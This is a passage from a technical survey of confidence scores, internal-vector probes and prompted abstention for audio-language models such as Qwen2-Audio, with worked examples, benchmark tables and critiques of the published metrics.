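First-token probability is the simplest confidence score. The tester tells the model to begin its answer with the letter of an option, then reads the highest probability the model assigns to any first token. If A gets 0.70, B gets 0.20, and C and D get 0.05 each, the confidence is 0.70. This takes no computation beyond generating the answer.

Predictive entropy covers whole answers. The tester samples K answers y₁ to y_K to the input x, multiplies the token probabilities within each answer to get P(yᵢ | x), and averages the negative logarithms:

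H ≈ −(1/K) · Σᵢ ln P(yᵢ | x)

Long answers have low probabilities simply because they contain more tokens. A length-normalised version corrects for this by dividing by the number of tokens.

Both versions count differences in wording as uncertainty. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, addressed this by grouping answers that mean the same, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". A second language model checks whether each of two answers implies the other, and if both do, they go in the same group. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups, where P(cᵢ) is the total probability of the answers in group i, scaled so that all groups add up to 1:

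H = −Σᵢ P(cᵢ) · ln P(cᵢ)

The discrete form replaces P(cᵢ) with the share of samples in each group, so it doesn't need the model's probabilities. If seven of ten samples choose the dog and three choose the wolf, the discrete semantic entropy is −(0.7 · ln 0.7 + 0.3 · ln 0.3), or 0.61. If all ten choose the dog, it is −(1 · ln 1), or 0. An even split over four options gives ln 4, or 1.39.

Now suppose a model gives the dog a probability of 1 but phrases its answer in two equally likely ways. Its predictive entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. A second model uses only one wording for each animal but gives the dog a probability of 0.7 and the wolf 0.3. Its predictive entropy is lower, at 0.61, even though it is less certain of the answer. The first model's semantic entropy is correctly 0.

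On text models, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for length-normalised token entropy. But semantic entropy can group answers incorrectly. One model, asked when a television service was launched, sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date. The method put these in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

### Why two comparisons of audio models seem to disagree

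The two studies that compared self-assessment prompts also compared these scores on audio models, and their summaries seem to conflict. Kuan and colleagues concluded that measures based on meaning generally beat those based on tokens. Grace and Wang found that first-token probability, a token-based measure, performed best on average, with an AUROC of 0.740 against 0.708 for discrete semantic entropy from ten samples.

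The two studies tested different token measures. Kuan and colleagues used predictive entropy and its length-normalised version, both of which cover the whole answer, and did not test first-token probability. The table shows both studies' results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The first three columns of AUROCs come from Kuan and colleagues, and the last two come from Grace and Wang.

| Benchmark | Predictive entropy | Length-normalised entropy | Discrete semantic entropy | Discrete semantic entropy, repeated | First-token probability |
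|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.815 | 0.853 |
| MMAR | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.697 | 0.742 |
| MMSU | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.794 | 0.821 |
| SAKURA | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.754 | 0.806 |
| AQUA-Bench | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.703 | 0.729 |

The studies nearly agree on discrete semantic entropy, so the simplest reading is that whole-answer entropy does worst, semantic entropy does better, and first-token probability does slightly better still. But nobody has tested all three on the same set of answers. The instruction to begin with a letter may also matter, because it makes the model express its whole decision in one token, where differences in wording can't affect the measurement.

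First-token probability may also show differences in confidence that repeated sampling misses. A model that gives its answer a probability of 0.97 will repeat it in all ten samples about 74% of the time, and one that gives 0.999 will do so 99% of the time. Discrete semantic entropy is therefore usually 0 for both answers, but first-token probability still ranks the second above the first.

The methods rank less consistently on tests of unanswerable questions and invented sounds. Length-normalised entropy reached 0.75 and discrete semantic entropy 0.71 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni on AQUA-Bench. The figures for Audio Flamingo 3 on Audio-Hallucination were 0.78 and 0.74. A team with access to probabilities should still try the first token first, because it needs no extra samples, and use ten samples only if they do better on its own recordings.

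### What rejecting uncertain answers gains

A rejection-accuracy curve shows how accurate a system will be after it withholds its most uncertain answers, which AUROC doesn't measure. To draw the curve, the tester removes answers one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and plots the accuracy of those that remain.

In the five-answer example used earlier for AUROC, uncertainty rises from answer 1 to answer 5, and answers 3 and 5 are wrong. Accuracy is 60% with all five answers. Removing the most uncertain answer each time raises accuracy to 75% without answer 5, lowers it to 67% without answer 4, which was right, and raises it to 100% without answer 3. The area under the curve (AURAC) is the average accuracy over the five steps, about 0.80 here.

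AURAC depends heavily on the model's accuracy, so comparing AURACs alone can favor the worse confidence signal. For a model with accuracy *a*, a useless score gives an area of about *a*, while a perfect score gives *a* − *a* · ln *a*, because accuracy on the kept answers stays at 100% until the system keeps more answers than the model got right. In Kuan and colleagues' test, Audio Flamingo 3 got only 18% of AQUA-Bench right. Discrete semantic entropy ranked its answers well, with an AUROC of 0.82, but the AURAC was 0.34, and even a perfect score would have reached only 0.49. The smaller Qwen2.5-Omni got 89% right on Audio-Hallucination, and its P(True) score had an AURAC of 0.93 even though its AUROC was 0.55, close to guessing.

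The gain can be large when the model is reasonably accurate and the confidence score is good. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered 71% of MMAU questions correctly, and its AURAC was 0.90 with discrete semantic entropy and 0.81 with predictive entropy, out of a possible 0.95.

### Answers in the model's own words

Voice assistants answer in their own words, not with the letter of an option. Grace and Wang ran a test without options, in which a small language model, Qwen3-4B, compared each free-form answer with the reference. Average accuracy on the four benchmarks fell from 57.6% with options to 36.6% without them.

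Uncertainty still predicted errors, though less well. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.697, and agreement, the share of ten samples that mean the same as the main answer, averaged 0.693. Maximum token entropy, the highest entropy of the model's prediction at any token in the answer, reached 0.694. It performed about as well as drawing ten samples but needed only one answer.

The first token is a weaker guide here, probably because many answers open with a word such as "The" that doesn't commit the model to a particular answer. First-token entropy scored about 0.68 on average across the published results. Its gap with semantic entropy was widest for Audio Flamingo 3 on MMAR, where it scored 0.586 against 0.697. A system that gives free-form replies should measure confidence over the whole reply.

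Marking errors may lower these AUROCs, since a right answer that Qwen3-4B marks wrong counts against a score that correctly rated it as confident.

### Whether confidence depends on the audio

A model can be confident because the audio clearly supports an answer or because the question and options suggest one. Grace and Wang separated these two causes by removing either the question or the audio and leaving the rest of the input unchanged. The table gives averages over four models and five benchmarks.

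| Input | Accuracy | AUROC of first-token probability | Average first-token entropy | Average discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 57.7% | 0.740 | 0.058 | 0.54 |
| No question | 54.2% | 0.730 | 0.064 | 0.59 |
| No audio | 39.9% | 0.632 | 0.075 | 0.67 |

Removing the audio lowered accuracy by 17.8 points and AUROC by about 0.1, while removing the question lowered both only slightly. The options often make the question obvious. Given "a dog barking" and "a car horn", a model can pick the option that matches the audio.

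First-token entropy rose by only 0.016 without the audio, but the scale makes any change look small. Grace and Wang divide the entropy by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so a value of 1 would mean that every token in the vocabulary was equally likely. With a typical vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, an even guess among four options comes to only 0.12. The models' entropy rose by over a quarter, from about half that of an even guess to just under two-thirds.

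Some of the remaining confidence is justified, because models can answer some questions without the audio. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, tested eight models on three benchmarks and found that the models kept, on average, 60% to 72% of their accuracy without audio. One question asks for the source of the "moo sound", which a model can answer from the text alone. Qwen2-Audio scored 63.9% on MMAU with the audio and 38.3% without it, compared with 25% for guessing.

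The fall in AUROC is also partly unavoidable. Without the recording, many correct answers are lucky guesses, which no score can separate from unlucky ones. For a voice system, it matters more whether confidence falls as much as accuracy does. Measuring ECE with and without the audio would show this, but Grace and Wang report only AUROCs and average scores.

They did test a score that directly measures how much the audio contributes. The model answers once with the recording and once with silence in its place. If its chosen option has probability p with the recording and p₀ with silence, the score is p · (p − p₀). An option that rises from 0.2 to 0.8 when the recording is present scores 0.48, while one that rises from 0.7 to 0.8 scores 0.08. On SAKURA, this score beat first-token probability for all four models (0.863 against 0.771 for Audio Flamingo 3). On MMAU, it did worse for all four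 (0.651 against 0.860 for Audio Flamingo 3), probably because it treats a correct answer as doubtful if the model could have worked it out from the text.

Complete removal is an extreme case, and neither comparison measured how entropy changed as noise increased. The nearest evidence comes from clips with many sounds and clips with the wrong sound. In the yes-or-no tests by Lee and colleagues, the models' confidence in their correct answers fell as clips contained more sounds, but their confidence in wrong answers showed no consistent trend. The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers was therefore smaller in clips with many sounds, where a warning would be most useful.

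*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) replaced the audio or another part of the input with content from a different example. The ten models it tested stayed highly confident throughout. Asking them to reason step by step brought most models' abstentions closer to human judgements but made their probabilities more overconfident.

### When every sample gives the same invention

Semantic entropy did no better than chance when Nesterenko and colleagues tried it on Qwen2-Audio. They sampled ten answers to each of their 235 unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions and tested whether the score could identify the questions the model would answer anyway. The AUROC was 0.506, with a 95% interval of 0.405 to 0.600.

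For 92% of the questions, the model either answered in all ten samples or declined in all ten. The researchers conclude that when it answers, it invents the same answer each time. If so, the semantic entropy of those answers is 0. It is also 0 for ten refusals and for ten correct answers to an answerable question, because those samples agree with each other too. No cutoff can separate these cases, and drawing a hundred samples instead of ten would hardly help.

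Only 25 of the 235 questions were in the smaller of the two groups being compared, so the evidence is weaker than the total suggests. Samples with the same verdict may also contain different answers. For example, a model could invent ten different names and get the verdict "answered" each time, and its entropy would be high. Publishing the number of distinct answers per question would show how often this happened. Still, the interval excludes the AUROCs of 0.70 and above that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B reached on most multiple-choice benchmarks.

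Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and wrote that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong. They left out SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions because those questions are meant to provoke mistakes, and such mistakes tend not to be arbitrary.

Text models show the same weakness. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples from errors that varied. Semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. The low scores are almost guaranteed by definition, since an error that never varies has no entropy. Less predictably, token probabilities did little better on repeated errors, at 0.46 to 0.63. Larger models made fewer varying errors but not fewer repeated ones, so disagreement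 between samples may catch a smaller share of their mistakes.

Methods that look for disagreement between a model's own answers, including majority votes and the share of answers that harmless changes alter, can detect answers that vary but not an error that the model repeats consistently. A second model may help, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Two audio models might share more errors if noise has covered the same word for both.

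Another approach is to change the input so that the right answer changes too. In *FESTA* (2025), the team behind the temporal reasoning study, Bhattacharya, Kulkarni and Ganapathy, combine such changes with harmless ones. If k is the share of harmless versions on which the model keeps its answer, and c the share of answer-changing versions on which it gives a different one, the uncertainty is

U = −ln k − ln c

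Suppose a model says that a clip contains three kinds of sound. It keeps that answer in all ten harmless versions, so the first term is 0. The tester then adds a new kind of sound in ten other versions, but the model changes its answer in only two of them, so the second term is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The model would have looked perfectly stable if tested on the harmless versions alone. A model that keeps its answer in nine harmless versions and changes it in nine of the others scores only 0.21.

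The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2-Audio on 100 questions per task. The researchers also asked the model to state its confidence, which few others have tried with audio.

| Task | Entropy of sampled answers | Stated confidence | *FESTA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Duration | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Counting | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

Stated confidence scored between 0.40 and 0.54 for SALMONN, but it did surprisingly well for the other model, matching *FESTA* on the duration task. *FESTA* scored at least 0.66 for both models on every task.

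The method works without access to probabilities, but it needs about 20 extra queries per question, which is slow for a live conversation. The tester must also know how to alter the input so that the right answer changes. This is easy for counting sounds but harder for an arbitrary spoken request. For example, a voice assistant might silence the part of the recording that supposedly contains "Boston" and query the model again. If the output is still "Boston", the name probably didn't come from that part. The published tests cover only multiple-choice questions, so nobody yet knows how well the method would work on speech.

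## Predicting failure from the model's internal representations

If a model invents the same answer every time, repeated sampling reveals no disagreement, but its internal vectors may still differ from those that produce a correct answer. Researchers use probes to look for such differences. In two studies of Qwen2-Audio, probes predicted transcription errors from the audio encoder's vectors and answers that the recording doesn't support from the language model's vectors, respectively.

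### Training a probe fairly

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on many inputs, saves a vector h from a chosen layer for each one, and labels the vector by whether the output was right. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes the score Wh + b. Training adjusts the weights W and the constant b but leaves the model unchanged.

Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (*Beyond Transcription*, 2025) trained linear probes to tell error-free transcripts from those with the highest WERs. The probes used the language model's vector at the end of each transcript. For Qwen2-Audio, accuracy was 70.2% on LibriSpeech and 83.6% on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. For the speech recogniser Whisper, it was 93.4% and 88.1%. Each test set had just over 100 transcripts, so the 70.2% could be off by about 9 points either way.

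When several questions share a recording, a probe may score well by learning to recognise the recording rather than by detecting failure. In one comparison by Nesterenko and colleagues, the AUROC was close to 1.0 when questions about the same passage appeared in both the training and the test data, but fell to about chance when all the questions about a passage were kept in one or the other.

A probe may also learn which questions are hard. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a study of text models, controls for this by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Early in the models' reasoning, the internal vectors added little to a baseline that included question difficulty, but they still distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question.

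The baseline should be strong, too. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the prompt, the answer's text, token probabilities and agreement between samples into one baseline for text models. Adding internal vectors raised the AUROC by only about 0.004 when the models had to recall security identifiers, and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The vectors alone did very well on the recall task, but for one model, just the identifier it had written was enough to reach an AUROC of 0.983. The audio studies compare their probes with one output signal at a time, so we don't know what the probes would add to a combined baseline.

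### The encoder-based predictor

Javadi and colleagues trained their predictor on the output of the audio encoder, which is available before the language model generates any text. The predictor sorts recordings into the four classes described earlier, from reliable to severe degradation. Its training labels are based on the model's own transcripts.

The encoder produces a sequence of vectors h₁ to h_T, and the predictor gives each one a weight:

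αₜ = exp(w · hₜ + b) / Σₛ exp(w · hₛ + b)

The predictor learns w and b during training. The weights add up to 1. Suppose a recording has three vectors for which w · hₜ + b is 0, 0 and 2. Their weights are about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. The predictor multiplies each vector by its weight and adds the results into a single vector for the recording. This vector passes through a layer of 256 units and then a layer with one output per class.

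The researchers score the predictor by macro-F1. For each class, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of recordings assigned to the class that belong there) and recall (the share of the class's recordings that the predictor finds). Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the four F1 scores, so rare and common classes count equally.

The in-domain test uses new speakers, noises and simulated rooms from the same collections as the training data. The cross-domain test replaces all the collections, using speech from LJSpeech, recorded city noise and echoes measured in real rooms. The table gives macro-F1 in percent for the in-domain test, then for the cross-domain test.

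| Method | Qwen2-Audio | Phi-4-Multimodal | MOSS-Audio-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact SNR of the mixture | 57.9 / 51.6 | 60.7 / 54.4 | 55.4 / 52.0 |
| NISQA, estimated speech quality | 45.7 / 45.9 | 52.5 / 49.0 | 56.1 / 53.0 |
| TorchAudio-SQUIM, estimated intelligibility | 57.5 / 55.0 | 57.9 / 55.0 | 62.3 / 63.6 |
| Mean token probability | 66.2 / 66.2 | 80.8 / 79.8 | 73.5 / 74.9 |
| Mean token entropy | 66.7 / 61.5 | 81.9 / 79.5 | 74.8 / 76.8 |
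| Fe-WER, estimated from audio and transcript | 70.8 / 64.7 | 75.4 / 70.5 | 72.3 / 69.2 |
| Encoder-based predictor | 81.1 / 78.1 | 87.0 / 83.5 | 83.0 / 81.6 |

The predictor does best in every column, and it loses at most 3.5 points on the new collections. Its lead over the best alternative ranges from 3.8 points for Phi-4-Multimodal to 11.9 for Qwen2-Audio across domains. For Phi-4-Multimodal, a team that can wait for a transcript would get most of the benefit by using token probabilities instead, with only three cutoffs to fit.

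Those cutoffs also put the simpler methods at a disadvantage. The SNR, the quality scores and the token measures are each a single number, and the researchers chose the cutoffs to maximise accuracy, not macro-F1. For Qwen2-Audio, the predictor's in-domain lead over Fe-WER is 10.3 points on macro-F1 but 7.6 on accuracy (82.6% against 75.1%). Fe-WER is the fairest comparison because the researchers trained it on the same data, but it is a regression built on two other pretrained models. A classifier given both the encoder's vectors and the token probabilities might beat every method in the table.

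For Qwen2-Audio, the predictor puts 17.4% of recordings in the wrong class. Its average error is 0.18 when the classes are numbered 0 to 3, so nearly all of these mistakes must be only one class off. It correctly identifies 99.5% of reliable recordings, so it would rarely trigger a needless request to repeat.

Weighting some moments more than others mattered little. With a plain average over time instead of the learned weights, macro-F1 for Qwen2-Audio was still 79.7%. Vectors from deeper encoder layers generally gave better predictions in all three models.

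### How filtering may flatter the figures

The test recordings exclude noise levels near the class boundaries. They also exclude all pairs of speech and noise that failed the filters described earlier, which were 16.7% of the candidates for Qwen2-Audio. A deployed predictor would have to handle both kinds of cases.

If the discarded cases made up 16.7% of the test and the predictor got half of them right, including them would lower its accuracy from 82.6% to about 77%. The other methods would probably lose accuracy too, so the ranking may stay the same.

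The labelling could also give the predictor an advantage over the token measures. As described, a test recording's label comes from the range its noise level falls in, without a new transcription of that exact mixture. If the model garbles a mixture labelled "minor", its token probabilities may correctly indicate a bad transcription and still count as wrong.

The cross-domain test uses LJSpeech, which contains one person reading aloud, so the results don't cover spontaneous speech, short commands or several people talking at once.

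### Predicting unsupported answers

The probe by Nesterenko and colleagues instead predicts whether Qwen2-Audio will answer a question when the recording doesn't contain the answer. The method comes from Miftakhova and Zaytsev's (2026) work on text models, *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*. They argue that one sampled answer is a poor training label, because the same model may get a question right once and wrong the next time. They therefore sample ten answers and train the probe to predict the share that are wrong. On SQuAD, this raised AUROC by 0.005 to 0.048 compared with labels from a single answer.

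Nesterenko and colleagues used the same target with ridge regression, a linear method that discourages large weights. They ran each prompt, a recording and a question, through Qwen2-Audio and saved vectors from four of the language model's layers before it wrote a reply. At each layer they tried the vector at the last position of the prompt and averages over all positions, over the text and over the audio. The table gives the AUROC on 235 unanswerable questions.

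| Vectors used | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last position | 0.580 | 0.773 | 0.733 | 0.771 |
| Average over text | 0.709 | 0.698 | 0.695 | 0.747 |
| Average over all positions | 0.466 | 0.555 | 0.698 | 0.707 |
| Average over audio | 0.319 | 0.568 | 0.539 | 0.484 |

The best AUROC, 0.773, has a 95% interval of 0.671 to 0.863. It is probably somewhat too high because it was the best of 16 results, though several neighbouring results are almost as good. The smaller of the two groups being compared has only 25 questions, so moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the AUROC by 0.04. Even so, the interval doesn't overlap with that of semantic entropy, which did no better than chance on these questions.

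These results don't yet show that the probe could be used to decide when a model should decline to answer. The researchers left answerable questions out of the probe's training and evaluation because grading ten answers to each would have taken 1,410 more judgements. The probe's scores on those questions are therefore unknown, and a cutoff that catches many invented answers might also block many correct ones.

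### Why the signals are in different places

Nesterenko and colleagues found no usable signal at the audio positions, while Javadi and colleagues got their best results from the audio encoder. These results are compatible because mishearing depends mainly on the recording, while whether an answer is supported depends on both the recording and the question. If a lorry drowns out a sentence, the transcript will probably be wrong whatever the user asks next. A passage about Luther, however, may support an answer about when he wrote something but not about who printed it.

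The order of the prompt may fully explain the null result. The language model processes its input from left to right, so the vector at each position depends only on the input up to that point. Prompts for Qwen2-Audio normally put the recording before the question, so the vectors at the audio positions are the same for every question about that recording and can't indicate whether a particular question has an answer. The vector at the last position could, because it comes after both the recording and the question.

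The two sets of recordings also differ. Nesterenko and colleagues used recordings of people reading aloud, with no added noise, so there was little variation in sound quality to detect. Repeating their test with noisy recordings might well produce a signal at the audio positions, but that signal would reflect mishearing.

The encoder also helps with sound events, because the question there is only whether a sound occurs in the recording. *REVE* (Song, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) used encoder vectors to check the sounds that audio-language models mention in their replies. On AudioSet, a collection of labelled sound clips, the check removed 92.9% of the mentions that the clips' labels didn't support, with a limit on how many correct mentions it could remove.

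### Signal Embedding Energy

Both probes need examples of failure to learn from. *SEE* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL, proposes a measure called Signal Embedding Energy (SEE) that needs only clean requests and recordings of pure noise.

The researchers feed both kinds of recording to the model, average the encoder's vectors over time, and find the main directions in which each kind varies. They keep the noise directions that are nearly at right angles to all the main directions of clean audio. For a new recording, SEE is the share of each vector's squared length that lies along the noise directions, averaged over time and over the later encoder layers:

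SEE = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖hₜQ‖² / ‖hₜ‖²

The columns of Q are the noise directions. If a vector is (3, 4) and the only noise direction is the second axis, the share of its squared length in that direction is 16/25, or 0.64. The published values range from about 0.4 to 11, so they are presumably percentages.

SEE's correlation with success on noisy audio was between −0.96 and −1.00 for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Step-Audio 2 mini. These correlations appear to be across noise levels, not individual recordings, so they may not show that SEE predicts failure better than a probe. Almost anything that rises steadily with noise would do well on such a test, including the noise level itself. A warning signal has to separate right answers from wrong ones at the same noise level, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how well SEE does this.

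A fixed cutoff would also be hard to set. SEE was 1.63 for traffic noise at 10 dB SNR but only 1.59 for shower noise at −10 dB, where the noise is ten times stronger relative to the speech. Shower noise was not among the sounds used to find the noise directions. Even if it does less harm than traffic noise, SEE should be higher when the SNR is 20 dB lower.

Denoising the audio often raised SEE, which fits *RSA-Bench*'s finding that denoisers made Qwen2-Audio's transcripts worse. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried subtracting the noise directions from the encoder's internal vectors. They report that this beat four denoisers by 6.7% on average. On noisy music questions, however, it gained only 0.3 to 1 percentage point over leaving the audio alone, or one to three questions out of 300. None of the denoisers helped on those questions. The directions that indicate noise apparently have little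 to do with why the models fail on them.

### Whether the models know

In *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You*, Javadi and colleagues conclude that the models contain useful information about their failures but don't reliably express it. They found that Qwen2-Audio usually predicts success when asked. Glazer and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about a speaker's gender, which a probe of the encoder identified with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 87.8% when they asked Qwen2-Audio. But they trained the probe on 2,000 labelled examples and gave Qwen2-Audio none.

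The title is justified in the loose sense of "know" used so far. In the ordinary sense, a person who knows they misheard can act on it, and a successful probe doesn't show that the model can do the same. Researchers use labels to train the probe to predict failure, and the language model may have no part that does the same job.

The encoder runs before the language model and gets nothing back from it, so its vectors depend only on the recording. They may not contain information about the model's own failures. The transfer of labels between models, described earlier, suggests that they mostly reflect how hard the recording is. Even for MOSS-Audio-8B, where borrowed labels did worst, shifting all three thresholds by the same number of decibels cut the average loss from 11.3 points to 2.1, compared with 1.9 when each threshold had its own shift. So most of the information the predictor needed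 about MOSS-Audio-8B in particular was one number, which the researchers measured from outside the model.

The predictor clearly beats general measures of quality, and even the exact SNR. The encoder's vectors must therefore contain information about how the noise affects these particular words, as well as how noisy the recording is. But that information could reflect how difficult the recording is for speech recognisers in general, which the quality measures weren't designed to predict. NISQA, for example, estimates how listeners would rate a recording.

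A fairer test would train the same classifier on the same labels, but with vectors from a speech encoder that the audio-language model doesn't use. If it did equally well, the signal would be about the recording rather than the model. Another test would use only recordings that one model transcribes correctly and another gets wrong. General difficulty can't explain which of the two fails, so a predictor that could still tell would be using something specific to the model. Javadi and colleagues have the data for the second test, since they labelled the same pairs for three models.

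### The intervention that would decide it

To find out whether a model uses information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. Studies of emotion and intonation show that a probe can find information the model doesn't use in its answers. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, found that the internal vectors of DeSTA2.5-Audio separated spoken questions from statements perfectly, yet the model answered "statement" for every clip unless the prompt spelled out the intonation.

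In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, adding a direction to the vector from which the model produces its answer raised the share of angry clips it identified as angry from 36.6% to 100%. The signal can therefore change the answer. But a strong enough edit also flips the answers for some clips from the opposite class, so it biases the model towards one answer rather than helping it recognize what is in the audio.

Swapping natural vectors between recordings gives a cleaner test. In Peng and Nuchged's *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026), probes identified emotion with 75.2% accuracy on average, while the models' answers were right 47.4% of the time. The researchers paired clips that had the same speaker and words but different emotions, then copied four directions from one clip to the other. These directions carried emotion but didn't feed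 directly into the answer options. Copying them changed at most 2.1% more answers than copying random directions did, while copying the directions that do feed into the options changed up to 36.3% more.

The same design would work for reliability, though none of these studies tried it. A researcher would add the same noise to one utterance at two strengths, so that the model transcribes one version correctly and garbles the other. While the model processes the clearer version, the researcher would replace its activations with those from the noisier version, but only along the directions that predict failure. The researcher would then ask the model whether its transcription would be reliable and, in a separate run with the same edit, have it transcribe the recording.

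If the transcript stays correct but the probability of "Yes" falls more than it does after swapping random directions, the model would be using the signal to judge its own output, and it would be fair to say that it "knows". If the transcript also goes wrong, the edit may only have made the recording harder to transcribe. If neither changes, the model probably doesn't use what the probe detects, although it might use the same information in other directions. To prevent the model from recovering the original signal elsewhere, the researcher may need to make the swap at several layers, as Billa did when erasing text information from speech models.

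Measuring how much Qwen2-Audio's probability of "Yes" differs between the clearer and the noisier version is a simpler check and should come first. If the probability hardly differs even when the model receives the whole noisy recording, swapping a few directions is unlikely to reveal a hidden judgement.

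## Prompting and training models to decline when they should

Probes and token probabilities separate many of Qwen2-Audio's failures from its successes, but the model rarely declines on its own. Researchers have tried to change this by telling models they may decline and by training them to do so. Ma and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen2-Audio with the 1,000 public questions of MMAU. With the ordinary prompt, the model answered 556 questions correctly and 444 wrongly, and declined none.

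### Adding one sentence to the prompt

The easiest method is to add a sentence after the answer options telling the model to output "IDK" if it doesn't know the answer. A text model, GPT-4o-mini, then sorts each reply into one of the options or "I don't know". With the extra sentence, Qwen2-Audio got 521 questions right and 329 wrong, and declined 150.

The same sentence had almost no effect on Qwen-Audio-Chat, the previous model in the series, which declined 0.7% of the questions. SALMONN declined 70.2%, and its correct answers fell from 436 to 183. The effect also varies between tests of a single model. In the study by Nesterenko and colleagues, permission to decline made Qwen2-Audio refuse most of the answerable questions in one test and almost none in another. A team that changes its model or its type of question therefore has to measure over-refusal again.

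### Truthfulness, reliability and the Reliability Gain Index

Ma and colleagues define truthfulness as the share of questions that the model does not answer wrongly. For the prompted model this is (521 + 150) / 1,000, or 67.1%. A model that declined everything would score 100%, so they combine truthfulness with accuracy in a score called reliability:

Reliability = rejection rate × accuracy + (1 − rejection rate) × truthfulness

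The prompted model's reliability is 0.15 × 0.521 + 0.85 × 0.671, or 64.9%, up from 55.6% before prompting. But a model can raise its reliability even if it can't tell which of its answers are wrong. If Qwen2-Audio had kept its original answers and declined 15% of the questions at random, its accuracy would have been 47.3%, its truthfulness 62.3% and its reliability 60.0%. Nearly half of the gain could therefore have come from random refusals. Ma and colleagues show that random refusals raise reliability whenever the share of questions refused is smaller than the model's original error rate.

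They propose the Reliability Gain Index (RGI) to correct for this. Let N_w be the number of questions that the model originally got wrong and N_ww the number that it still gets wrong afterwards. N_c and N_cc are the same counts for right answers. Then

Δ_Hum = (N_w − N_ww) / N_w

Δ_Con = (N_c − N_cc) / N_c

RGI = log(Δ_Hum / Δ_Con)

Δ_Hum is meant to measure the gain in humility and Δ_Con the gain in over-caution. Refusing at random lowers both groups by the same proportion, which gives an RGI of 0.

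The published results don't follow these formulas. For the prompt, the paper reports a Δ_Hum of 19.0% and a Δ_Con of 13.1%. If 19.0% referred to the 444 wrong answers, 84 of them would have stopped being wrong and 360 would have stayed wrong. Yet the model gave only 329 wrong answers in total. The numbers do add up if both percentages are shares of all 1,000 questions, so that 190 answers stopped being wrong and 131 stopped being right. The published RGI of 0.16 is then the base-10 logarithm of 190/131. From these figures one can work out what happened to every group of answers:

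| Original answer | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 425 | 75 | 56 | 556 |
| Wrong | 96 | 254 | 94 | 444 |
| Total | 521 | 329 | 150 | 1,000 |

The choice of denominator changes the RGI that random refusals would produce. With the published formula, Qwen2-Audio would score about −0.10 by refusing at random, because it starts with more right answers than wrong ones.

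A more serious problem is that the formulas count every changed answer, though Ma and colleagues describe them as counting refusals. The prompt made 171 answers switch between right and wrong, more than it turned into refusals. Those switches alone would have produced an RGI of 0.11. The refusals in the table are better evidence of awareness than the RGI.

### How much better than refusing at random

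Qwen2-Audio declined 94 of the questions it had got wrong (21.2%) and 56 of those it had got right (10.1%). If it had declined the same 150 questions' worth at random, it would have removed about 67 wrong answers and 83 right ones. The difference is far too large to be chance, but the model got only a third of the way from random refusal to declining 150 wrong answers and no right ones.

The accuracy of the answers the model still gave rose from 55.6% to 61.3%. Refusals accounted for only 3.2 points of that rise. The rest came from the switched answers, more of which happened to change from wrong to right than the reverse. Treated as an uncertainty score with two values, the refusals have an AUROC of 0.56. AUROC puts two-valued scores at a disadvantage, so a fairer comparison would withhold the 150 answers with the lowest token probability and count how many were wrong. Ma and colleagues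 don't report this, though it would take no extra runs of the model.

The average also hides a large difference between kinds of audio:

| Audio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Truthfulness after | Reliability after | Formerly wrong, declined | Formerly right, declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 61.0% | 58.3% | 76.3% | 73.0% | 40 of 130 (31%) | 20 of 203 (10%) |
| Music | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 65.2% | 28 of 150 (19%) | 14 of 184 (8%) |
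| Speech | 50.8% | 43.8% | 58.3% | 56.2% | 26 of 164 (16%) | 22 of 169 (13%) |

On speech, which matters most for a voice assistant, the refusals can't be told apart from random ones. The reliability score still rose there by more than 5 points, so it can be misleading.

### Step-by-step reasoning and a multi-step agent

Ma and colleagues tried two longer procedures, step-by-step prompting and an agent, which both include the same permission to decline. Step-by-step prompting gives the model worked examples and tells it to analyse the audio before answering. The agent runs the model three times, first to identify the recording as sound, music or speech, then to transcribe or describe it, and finally to answer the question with that transcript or description in the prompt.

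| Method | RGI, sound | RGI, music | RGI, speech | RGI, all | Formerly wrong, declined | Formerly right, declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 21.2% | 10.1% |
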